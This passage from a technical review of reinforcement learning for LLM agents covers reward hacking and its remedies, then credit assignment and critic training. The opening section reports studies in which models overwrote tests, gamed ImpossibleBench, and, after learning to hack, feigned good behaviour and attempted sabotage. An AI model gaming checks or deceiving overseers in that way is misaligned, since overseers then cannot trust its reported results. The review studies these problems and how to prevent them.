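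The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The Qwen2.5-7B model almost always overwrote the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone changed the target instead in every hack. Models trained on the game also later exploited tests in ordinary programming problems.

Khursheed and colleagues found a similar effect in more realistic coding environments with exploitable rewards. They measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution cannot pass. Training raised the cheating rate of their 20-billion-parameter model from 3% to 38% on one part of the benchmark, but only slightly on a second part based on larger software projects.

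An agent that learns to cheat may also learn other bad behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or in synthetic training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to feign good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded any of these. Safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but the bad behaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Because the researchers had told the model about the cheats, the study is better evidence of what can happen once a model learns to hack than of how often models discover hacks unaided.

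### Which remedies worked

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole. In the number game, calculating the reward from the original numbers and target would prevent both cheats from earning any. A developer who cannot run such a check on every attempt can still run it on a sample. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models with an evaluator with known leaks and keeps a strict one for auditing. If the pass rate rises on the leaky evaluator but not on the strict one, the policy is probably learning to cheat.

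Removing hacks from the imitation data also helps, provided that the filter is not the same test the hacks already passed. Reducing their share is no substitute for removing them. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks in a set of 2,000 examples. After reinforcement learning, one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked in about 19% of attempts when hacks made up 5% of the examples, and in roughly half when they made up 10% or 20%. A small Llama model reached about 80% in all three cases, though it took longer with fewer hacks.

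Some remedies leave the loophole open and change the training signal instead. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave models write access to the tests and compared a penalty from a judge model with adjusting the advantage of attempts that showed signs of a shortcut. Two versions of the advantage adjustment substantially reduced hacking in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models recovered their ability to solve the problems legitimately. When the loophole was closed, none of the remedies noticeably impaired ordinary training.

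Teaching the model rules in advance did much less. Khursheed and colleagues' model had learned a rule against gaming evaluations, but it still learned to cheat when the coding environments rewarded cheating. Continuing to reward it for following the rules during that training didn't reduce the cheating either. Monitors also caught a smaller share of its hacks than they did when the same model hadn't had the rule training.

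MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to prevent the wider bad behaviour: stopping the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the prompt during training describes the hack as acceptable. With this prompt, the model still learned to hack, but hacking no longer led to sabotage and deception. The timing and form of the message may matter. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny in which documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to hack.

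## Deciding which action in a long episode earned the reward

A reward that no agent can cheat is still only one number for an episode that may contain a hundred actions. GRPO applies that number equally to every action. PPO uses a trained critic to divide it among them, and since 2024 researchers have developed several ways to do this without training a value network.

### Credit as a comparison

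The *credit* of an action is the difference it makes to the expected result. To measure it, imagine two copies of an episode that have reached the same state $s$. The agent takes the action $a$ in one copy and an alternative $a'$ in the other, and both copies then continue under the same conditions:

$$\text{credit}(a)=\mathbb E[R\mid s,a]-\mathbb E[R\mid s,a'],\qquad a'\sim q$$

Here $q$ is the rule for choosing the alternative. Zhang gives a fuller version of this definition in a survey and asks researchers to state which policy finishes the episode, where the episode stops, what scores it and how they treat chance events. Changing any of these changes the quantity they measure.

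Suppose the search agent has its list of results and will succeed 80% of the time if it opens the first page, 70% if it opens the second, and 50% if it answers without reading anything. Opening the second page has a credit of +0.2 compared with answering at once and −0.1 compared with opening the first page. If the comparison is with an action drawn from the policy itself, the credit is the advantage. A policy that opens each page 40% of the time and answers at once the other 20% succeeds 70% of the time overall, so the advantage of opening the second page is zero for that policy.

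An action's credit is the difference it made to the outcome, which a prediction of success doesn't measure. The agent has a 70% chance of success after opening the second page, but we can't tell from that number alone whether opening the page helped. A judgement that a step looks sensible is an even worse measure of credit. Checking a fact on a third website looks careful, but it earns no credit if the agent would have given the same answer anyway. A clumsy query can earn a lot if no other query would have found the right page.

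Process reward models score each step of an attempt. Zhang argues that such a model is a way of assigning credit, since it breaks the final reward into parts. How well it does this depends on what the scores mean. In Math-Shepherd, an early method for mathematics, a step counts as correct if enough of the continuations sampled after it reach the right answer. The score therefore predicts success, and the trainer must subtract the score before the step from the score after it to get the step's credit. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.90 is a small mistake, even though 0.90 is a high score.

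Adding up the raw scores also lets the policy collect more reward by writing extra safe steps. Zhang describes a method called PURE that values a state by the lowest score still to come instead of the sum, so good steps cannot make up for a bad one. Step scores can mislead evaluation too. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that the signals used to train and evaluate an agent may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. Such an evaluation would repeat the mistakes of the training.

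### What makes agents harder than single answers

Zhang gives these typical lengths for one attempt.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on realistic websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
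| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |

Assigning credit in agent episodes is hard partly because they are long, and partly because their text leaves out information that affects what happens next. A competition solution can have as many tokens as a shopping episode, but its text contains nearly all of that information. In an agent's episode, a database has rows that the agent never queried, and a website keeps session data that it never displays. When the agent fails, the cause may be a bad decision, missing information, or a reasonable search that happened to find nothing, and most methods cannot distinguish between these. Of 42 methods that Zhang audited in detail, 32 tried to cope with the lack of checks on intermediate steps, but only 10 addressed hidden state.

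Agents also work in environments that are hard to return to an earlier state. A trainer can test a step in a mathematical solution by feeding the text up to that point back into the model and sampling new endings, but can't undo an email the agent has sent. Even with plain text, the restart may be imperfect, because re-reading the text does not restore the model's exact internal state. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Matteson in which this added noise to the credit assigned to individual tokens, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ.

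An agent's actions vary more than the steps of a proof. It may choose a debugging strategy in one turn and tidy the format of a report in the next. The turn is still a natural unit for dividing credit, since the critic that Ren and colleagues examined changed its predictions mostly between turns.

Finally, Zhang expects most of an agent's turns to be routine and a few to decide the outcome. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in mathematical solutions, where most steps barely changed the chance of a correct answer. But a wasted step does much less harm in a twenty-line proof than in a software task, where spreading one reward evenly also rewards or punishes dozens of routine turns.

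### Two worlds with the same log

Zhang gives a small example in which logging more episodes never helps to work out an action's credit.

To make it concrete, suppose an agent can search either index A or index B. Half the time a banner appears on its screen, and the agent then chooses A. Without the banner it chooses B. It succeeds every time. The log records the page's text, the choice and the result, but not the banner. Two different worlds fit this log:

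| Banner | Agent's choice | Logged result | Other choice in world 1 | Other choice in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | A | Success | B would fail | B would succeed |
| Not shown | B | Success | A would succeed | A would fail |

In world 1, index A always works and index B works half the time, so choosing A instead of B has an average credit of +0.5. In world 2, the average credit for the same choice is −0.5. The two logs are identical, so no analysis of them can determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

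Restoring the situation and trying both indexes would show how much the choice of index affected the reward. Zhang proves that the average difference between such paired runs is an unbiased estimate of credit if both runs start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. Logs alone are enough to estimate credit only if no unrecorded factor affects both the choice and the result, and if the agent sometimes makes each choice.

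A training run can usually meet the first of these conditions by recording everything the policy saw. Any remaining variation in the policy's choices then comes from random sampling, which is unrelated to the hidden facts. The problem returns when the log omits part of the input, such as a screenshot, or when a method treats two situations as the same even though the policy saw different things.

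### RAGEN's "echo trap"

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, described one way that training agents on whole-episode rewards goes wrong. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three small games: a choice between gambling machines, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid and sometimes slips. They used a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop's shopping tasks. Each episode had at most five turns, and each batch contained 16 attempts from each of eight starting points.

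Performance on the gambling and Sokoban tasks improved and then collapsed. Early in training, the agents reasoned about the gambling task in varied ways, but later they repeated the same few phrases whatever the situation. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap".

The symptoms appeared in a fairly consistent order. The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often narrowed first, and the randomness of the model's output became erratic. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, when the average reward was still near its best. The average didn't collapse until step 90. Once the size of the gradient jumped suddenly, the run usually did not recover.

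Zhang treats the echo trap as an example of what sparse feedback on whole episodes can cause. But the experiments don't establish that poor credit assignment was the cause. The gambling task has only one turn, so there was no credit to divide between turns, and training still collapsed. PPO's critic gave each token its own advantage, which delayed the collapse on the gambling and Sokoban tasks but did not prevent it. GRPO was more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake, and neither method collapsed on WebShop.

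The most effective remedy also did not change how credit was assigned to actions. Wang and colleagues trained only on the starting points where rewards varied most between attempts. This helped PPO more than GRPO. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping three quarters of the attempts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping half prevented the collapse.

### Re-running from intermediate points

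VinePPO keeps PPO's update and replaces the critic with a direct measurement. From each state $s_t$ in a training episode, the current policy writes $K$ new continuations, $\eta_1$ to $\eta_K$, and the average of their rewards becomes the state's value:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

The continuations are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy. The gradient is correct on average for any $K$, and a larger $K$ makes it less noisy. Kazemnejad and colleagues used $K=9$ and computed one advantage for each reasoning step.

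In the episode where the agent searched, read a page and answered correctly, suppose ten re-runs from each state give four successes from the question alone, seven from the list of results and eight after the agent has read the page. The advantages are then +0.3 for the search, +0.1 for reading and +0.2 for the answer. The critic in the earlier example valued the state after reading too low, at 0.6, which gave that step a temporal-difference error of −0.1. Re-running corrects the sign here, but estimates from ten re-runs are noisy. If the true success rates are 0.7 and 0.8, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.19, and reading would get a negative advantage roughly one time in five.

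Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model on the math datasets GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in every case, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. Not having to store a critic also saved 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

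They also checked PPO's critic against near-exact values from 256 re-runs per state. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which by the usual measure meant it was well trained. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. It could predict success fairly well but couldn't compare actions, which is necessary for assigning credit.

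Re-runs take much more work for an agent. Nine re-runs from every turn of a 64-turn software episode would take as many turns as about 290 further episodes. The trainer also has to restore the files, databases and running programs at each point, which is rarely possible on a live website. If a tool's replies are random, the change in value after a search depends partly on the particular reply, so isolating the effect of the query means running the search again too. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO only on mathematics, where these problems don't arise.

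### Comparing episodes that pass through the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, get comparisons from episodes that GRPO has already paid for. Eight attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same room or the same page of a shop. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that the agent took in that state and compares the returns that followed:

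$$A^S(a_t)=\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(\text{returns from the same state})}{F},\qquad A(a_t)=A^E+\omega A^S(a_t)$$

$A^E$ is the usual advantage for the whole episode, $R_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$, and $F$ is either the standard deviation of the returns in the comparison or 1. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

Suppose the search agent makes four attempts at one question. Attempts 1, 2 and 3 use the same query and get the same results. Attempts 1 and 2 then open the right page and succeed, while attempt 3 opens a useless one and fails. Attempt 4 starts with a poor query and also fails. With $F=1$ and no discounting, $A^E$ is +0.5 for every step of a success and −0.5 for every step of a failure. The combined advantages are less uniform:

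| Attempt | Search | Open a page | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1.00 | +0.83 | +0.50 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.17 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Two of the three attempts that saw the good list of results succeeded, so the baseline there is 0.67. Opening the useless page in attempt 3 therefore gets a larger penalty than any action after the poor query in attempt 4, which had already gone wrong by then. The good query gets +1, +1 and −1 over its three uses, which averages +0.33, while the poor query gets −1. The answers get no step credit because the agent never gave two different answers from the same state.

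A state can also recur within one episode, as in a WebShop example from Feng and colleagues. In one attempt the agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another it moves to the next page of results and fails. If the reward arrives three steps after the wrong click and one step after the right one, a discount of 0.95 per step gives returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.25 for the wrong click, +0.35 for the right click and −0.60 for moving on. This ranks the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Without the discount, the two clicks would have received equal credit.

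In 7-billion-parameter models, GiGPO with $F=1$ achieved success rates of 90.2% on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO and 80.4% and 68.7% for PPO with a critic. GiGPO's comparisons added 0.54 seconds to an iteration of about 363 seconds, roughly 0.15%. Removing either the episode advantage or the step advantage clearly worsened results in a smaller model.

The method's weakness is that it relies on matching repeated states. During training on ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of states occurred only once, but ALFWorld is a text game that describes the same room in the same words each time. Some of the early repetition also came from agents going in circles. Later in training, all eight attempts tended to follow much the same path. If they all take the same action in a state, any difference in their returns comes from what happened afterwards.

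Outside such games, the algorithm needs a rule for when two states count as the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), which formalises GiGPO, makes this rule an explicit part of the algorithm. A strict rule finds few matches, and without any matches GiGPO reduces to GRPO. A loose rule can repeat the mistake of the two worlds by treating different states as the same. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that matching by the current observation can group steps with different histories. An agent that has already read a product's description may see the same screen as one that hasn't, but what it read affects both its next click and its chance of success.

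*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser match for search agents, counting two searches as similar if the sets of documents they return overlap enough. The policy periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that mattered, and the trainer compares these citations across attempts. A turn cited by at least two successful attempts and no failed ones gets extra credit, and one cited only by failed attempts can get a larger penalty. If both successful and failed attempts cite a turn, the successful ones get no bonus for it.

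On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, Self-Credit beat the other methods tested, including GiGPO. Its lead over the strongest of them was 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so the 8.5-point lead amounts to about seven questions. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which is doubtful when one search depends on what an earlier one found.

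### Scoring actions in hindsight

After a success, one can ask how likely the agent would have been to take each action if it had known how the episode would end. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build this question into a method called HCAPO. It multiplies the discounted final reward by a ratio:

$$Q^H_t=\rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{h(a_t\mid s_t,\text{outcome})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

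The denominator is the action's ordinary probability, and $h$ is its probability given the outcome. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bayes' rule explains why the ratio measures credit:

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}$$

If a query raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, the ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. A policy that writes this query in 20% of all attempts therefore writes it in 35% of its successful attempts.

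Older versions of this idea trained a separate model to estimate $h$. HCAPO instead puts the successful outcome in the policy's prompt and measures the probability the policy then assigns to each action's tokens. This scoring takes only about 8.3% of training time because the model processes the existing episode rather than generating a new one. HCAPO then adds a normalised version of $Q^H$ to GRPO's advantage, except where doing so would lower the advantage of a step in a successful episode.

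In theory, an action's hindsight score should be divided by its ordinary probability, but Tan and colleagues divide it by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the episode, which can reverse the ranking. Suppose an episode has two actions, a surprising query with a probability of 0.1 beforehand and a hindsight score of 0.4, and a routine click with 0.98 for both. The proper ratios are 4 for the query and 1 for the click. Dividing by the average hindsight score of 0.69 instead gives 0.58 for the query and 1.42 for the click. The practical score therefore favors actions that look obvious once the outcome is known, even if they were just as obvious beforehand.

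HCAPO also provides little information about failures. When the final reward is 0, $Q^H$ is 0 at every step, so the ratio cannot distinguish the mistake that caused the failure from the good actions around it. Since the policy judges its own actions, Zhang regards the result as a reflection of the model's beliefs. An episode's success doesn't show whether an action caused it or the agent was lucky.

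HCAPO still outperformed GRPO in 7-billion-parameter models, scoring 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1%. Spreading the credit over neighbouring steps raised its ALFWorld score to 96.9%. After training, its WebShop agents needed about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO's. On search questions, HCAPO averaged 48.3% and GiGPO 47.2%. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. For WebShop, they quote the 72.8% that GiGPO scored with $F$ set to the standard deviation, but GiGPO scored 75.2% with $F=1$, which is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%.

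### Step rewards from log-ratios

The theory of DPO offers another source of step scores. In a predictable environment, the log-ratio between the best policy and the reference model at each turn is a temporal-difference error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, turn this result into a method called iStar. They train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, with DPO's loss on pairs of better and worse episodes, using the latest snapshot of the policy as the reference. The reward for a step is then

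$$r_\phi(a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

An action gets a high reward if the second model gives it a higher probability than the policy did. iStar normalises these rewards over all the steps in a group of attempts and adds them to the episode's advantage with a weight $\alpha$, much as GiGPO does. It doesn't need states to recur or the environment to restart. The two models train in turn on the same episodes.

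Liu and colleagues prove that their loss fits step rewards whose sum over an episode explains which episode was better. They do not show that each reward equals the step's credit, because the loss depends only on the episode's total. If every success contains both a certain query and a certain click, and no failure contains either, we cannot tell from the data which of the two deserves the reward. When a tool's replies are random, the second model may also reward the agent for good luck, as DPO on whole episodes does. Training this second language model also takes up much of the memory freed by dropping the critic.

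With a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, adding iStar to RLOO raised success from 77.4% to 86.5%. GiGPO scored 84.1%, but the standard deviations over three training runs were 2.8 points for iStar and 3.9 for GiGPO, so iStar's lead could easily be chance. The gap was wider on a visual version of Sokoban, where iStar scored 91.7% and GiGPO 85.9%. iStar also helped on SOTOPIA, where GiGPO has little to compare because hardly any two conversations pass through the same state.

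### Weighting by uncertainty

GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, takes both of GiGPO's advantages and changes how much each one counts at each step. The starting idea is that a choice is more likely to matter when the agent was unsure. Let $H_t$ be the average surprise of the tokens in turn $t$, meaning the negative log of the probability that the policy gave them, and $\bar H$ its mean over the episode. Then

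$$c_t=\frac{H_t}{\bar H},\qquad \lambda_t=\min\{0.5+0.25\,c_t,\ 1\},\qquad A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^E+\lambda_tA^S.$$

A turn of average surprise gets 75% of its advantage from the comparison within the state, and a turn with twice the average surprise gets all of its advantage from that comparison. The trainer already has the token probabilities needed to measure surprise, so the extra arithmetic takes 0.09 seconds in an iteration of about 372 seconds.

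The paper tests the weighting on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Weighting | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Episode advantage only | 85.9 |
| Step advantage only | 84.6 |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.1 |
| GACA's weights | 96.9 |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each episode | 88.5 |

Mixing the two advantages in any fixed proportion accounts for most of the gain. The shuffled weights did worse than the best fixed mixture, so it matters which steps get the weight, and surprise is evidently a useful guide. But each result comes from a single trained model, at the checkpoint that scored best in validation. GACA's error margin of 0.64 points reflects repeated tests of that one model, and a second training run might differ by more.

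Surprise is also an imperfect sign of importance. An agent may give similar probabilities to two wordings of the same query, which raises $H_t$ even though the choice makes no difference. It may also be confident in a wrong action at the step that decides the outcome, which keeps $H_t$ low. The paper's mathematical argument for the method assumes that wording varies little and that different actions lead to noticeably different results.

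### Comparing results across papers

The reported success rates, in per cent, show why ranking these papers would be unreliable, even though they share two benchmarks and often the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | Reported by | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Feng and colleagues | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | Liu and colleagues | – | 80.1 |
| GiGPO ($F=1$) | Feng and colleagues | 90.2 | 75.2 |
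| GiGPO | Liu and colleagues | – | 84.1 |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| iStar with RLOO | Liu and colleagues | – | 86.5 |
| GACA | *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 98.2 | 83.6 |

GRPO's score on WebShop differs by 14 points between two papers, which is more than any of these methods gained over GRPO in a direct comparison on that benchmark. GRPO in Liu and colleagues' tests even scored higher than GiGPO in Feng and colleagues' tests. Training software, the number of updates and the choice of checkpoint evidently matter as much as how credit is divided among actions. When the same paper tested both methods, GiGPO beat GRPO both times, by 9.1 and 4.0 points, so crediting individual steps does seem to help somewhat.

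The benefit of dividing credit between steps is now hard to measure on ALFWorld, because FlashREINFORCE solved nearly all of the familiar games without doing so. Episodes in ALFWorld and WebShop are also short. Most of the WebShop tests had a limit of 15 steps, while a software task can run past 100 turns.

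## Training a critic for long tool-using episodes

GiGPO and similar methods avoid training a critic, but they depend on several attempts at each task, and often on states that recur. A trained critic can give a forecast at every token even if the agent attempts the task only once. This helps only if the forecasts are good, and on long text PPO's critics were inaccurate enough to make the policy worse. Since 2025, researchers have traced this failure to several causes, most of which developers can address by changing how the critic learns.

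### Why PPO's critics failed on long text

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary PPO can fail when a model writes a long chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning, before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, using a program to check the answers. The model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. It scored 5.6% on AIME problems, while GRPO reached 35.8% under the same limit of 8,000 tokens.

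Their PPO run kept two settings from earlier work. It used $\lambda=0.95$, which is common for simulated robots and video games, and its critic started as a copy of a reward model, as InstructGPT's had.

The value of $\lambda$ affects the critic's training targets as well as the policy's advantages. With no discounting and one reward $R$ at the end of a $T$-token response, the target for the critic at token $t$ is

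$$\hat V_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{T-t-1}R.$$

With $\lambda=0.95$, a reward 200 tokens away has a weight of $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, in the critic's target. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own forecasts, on average about 20 tokens ahead. Information about the result therefore spreads backwards only about 20 tokens per round of training, except where the network generalises from later to earlier text. In a response of 8,000 tokens, the early forecasts may be almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

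Initializing the critic from a reward model biases it, because reward models tend to give unfinished responses lower scores. The critic's predictions then rise as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success has not changed.

Suppose the true chance of success stays at 0.5 throughout a 400-token response, while the critic's forecast climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. Each token then appears to raise the chance of success by 0.001. The average advantage should be zero at every token, but with $\lambda=0.95$ these errors add up to about +0.02 for most of the response. At the last token the critic predicts 0.6 and the average reward is 0.5, so the average advantage is −0.1, and it is negative for roughly the last 35 tokens. Yuan and colleagues measured a bias of this kind, which was most positive at the earliest tokens. They attribute the shrinking responses to this bias, since the checking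 program scored only the answer and did not favour short responses.

A critic can also predict the overall result fairly well and still miss what changes within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this *value flattening*. They stopped 64 mathematics responses from a 4-billion-parameter model at 19 points each and had the policy continue 128 to 256 times from each point. The success rate often changed sharply between points, while the critic's forecast hardly moved and occasionally moved in the wrong direction. They also found value flattening in FrozenLake, a maze where the success rate from each square is known, and the critic's forecasts became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

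These critics learned with $\lambda=1$, so the target at every token was simply the final reward. If $v_t$ is the forecast at token $t$ and $\bar v$ its average over the response, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the forecasts within the response, so training on any one response pushes them towards a single value. This is a problem because the critic is rarely trained on two continuations of the same long text. With unlimited data it would not be, because the true success rates still give the lowest average loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the forecasts also move closer together because neighbouring states share nearly all their text. The critic's internal representations of these states are therefore similar, so training at one token also changes the forecasts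 at nearby tokens.

Value flattening would help explain why the PPO critic in VinePPO's tests could predict success but not compare possible next steps.

### Pretraining the critic and separating the lambdas

Yuan and colleagues repaired the first two faults with a method called value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO:

1. Freeze the policy and have it generate responses. Train the critic to predict their actual rewards, with $\lambda=1$, until its error stops falling.
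2. Start PPO with this critic in place of one copied from a reward model.
3. In each round of PPO, compute the critic's targets with $\lambda=1$ and the policy's advantages with a smaller $\lambda$, such as 0.95.

Pretraining fits the critic to the policy before the critic's poor predictions can harm training. Setting $\lambda=1$ for the critic makes the full reward the target at every token, so the critic doesn't train on its own predictions. These targets are noisier, but regression tolerates noise better than the policy gradient does, so the policy keeps the smaller $\lambda$.

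Under the 8,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO. With twice that limit, it scored 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The responses no longer collapsed in length. The score also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of PPO, the policy scored 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 steps, and 25.1% with 150 steps, perhaps because the critic had begun to overfit by then.

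With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the policy scored 34.3% with $\lambda=0.9$, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1, so it benefited from a value below 1. The run described as lacking separate lambdas also scored 29.4% and matches the run with $\lambda=1$ on two other measures, so it apparently used 1 for both networks. The tests therefore don't show how a pretrained critic would have done with targets computed at 0.95.

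Using a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ can bias the policy gradient when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, because the advantage then includes the critic's later forecasts. Yuan and colleagues argue that such a critic adds no bias, but their argument holds only for the forecast subtracted as a baseline.

Pretraining a critic on responses from the initial policy can give it very few examples of long, correct responses. In the 35-billion-parameter model that Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied in *S3AC*, only 5.0% of responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct before reinforcement learning, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. They therefore pretrained the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. This critic predicted rewards better early in training than one pretrained on less varied responses, and the policy trained with it learned faster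 and performed better at the end. The two sets of pretraining data also differed in size, though, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

The critic's new output layer had only 2,048 weights but supplied over 99% of the squared length of the gradient in the first ten updates. Trainers commonly cap the gradient's length by scaling down the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so a huge gradient in one layer shrinks the update to the rest of the network. Starting the layer with smaller weights cut the critic's early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the cap from 1 to 10 reduced the share of capped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 with either cap.

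### A lambda that depends on length

A fixed $\lambda$ suits one length of response and no other. VAPO, by Yu Yue and colleagues (2025), adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the number of tokens $T$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

The estimate's average look-ahead, about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, is then $\alpha T$, so it grows in proportion to the response length. Shen and colleagues use $\alpha=1.5$, which gives $\lambda=0.9967$ for 200 tokens and $\lambda=0.99997$ for 20,000. In both cases the final reward has a weight of about 51% at the first token.

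Papers disagree on whether the policy should bootstrap at all. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that $\lambda=1$ worked best for the policy in its experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, which contradicts the drop from 41.9% to 29.4% in VC-PPO. VAPO's rule with $\alpha=1.5$ is a compromise that keeps some bootstrapping but gives the actual reward a large weight everywhere.

### Sparse, categorical and generative critics

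Li and colleagues observed flattening even with $\lambda=1$ for the critic, so that setting does not prevent it. Their method, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. The critic still makes a forecast at every token. Its squared error, adjusted for differences in the average forecast, fell by 36% at the first point, 11% at the second and 21% at the third.

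The policies improved as well. On seven mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% with SP³O, 37.6% with ordinary PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5%, 48.5% and 47.9%, respectively.

Training at three random points gave the smaller model 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, which does not fit the explanation well. Three random points in a response of several thousand tokens are rarely close together, so they should weaken both suspected causes of flattening almost as well as fixed points do. Good coverage of the end of the response may partly explain the difference. Without the fourth point, the average fell to 44.1% and a measure of repetitive text rose from 1.12 to 18.33.

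*Start Classifying* changes the critic's output from a single number to a probability for each of 101 small intervals covering the possible returns. The training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, so the critic learns by classification instead of regression. The trainer then uses the average of the predicted distribution in GAE as usual.

This *categorical critic* reduced the Brier score, a standard measure of prediction error, by 19.4% on prefixes of AIME solutions, with each prefix's success rate estimated from 256 continuations. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% with an ordinary PPO critic to 18.7%. For an agent that answers questions with a search engine, the average score on seven question sets rose from 44.9% to 47.1%.

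In the same experiments, the ordinary critic gave failures an average advantage of −0.60 and successes only +0.23, whereas the categorical critic gave about −0.46 and +0.46. The even split is weaker evidence than the Brier score, because a critic that always predicted 0.5 would also produce an even split, of −0.5 and +0.5.

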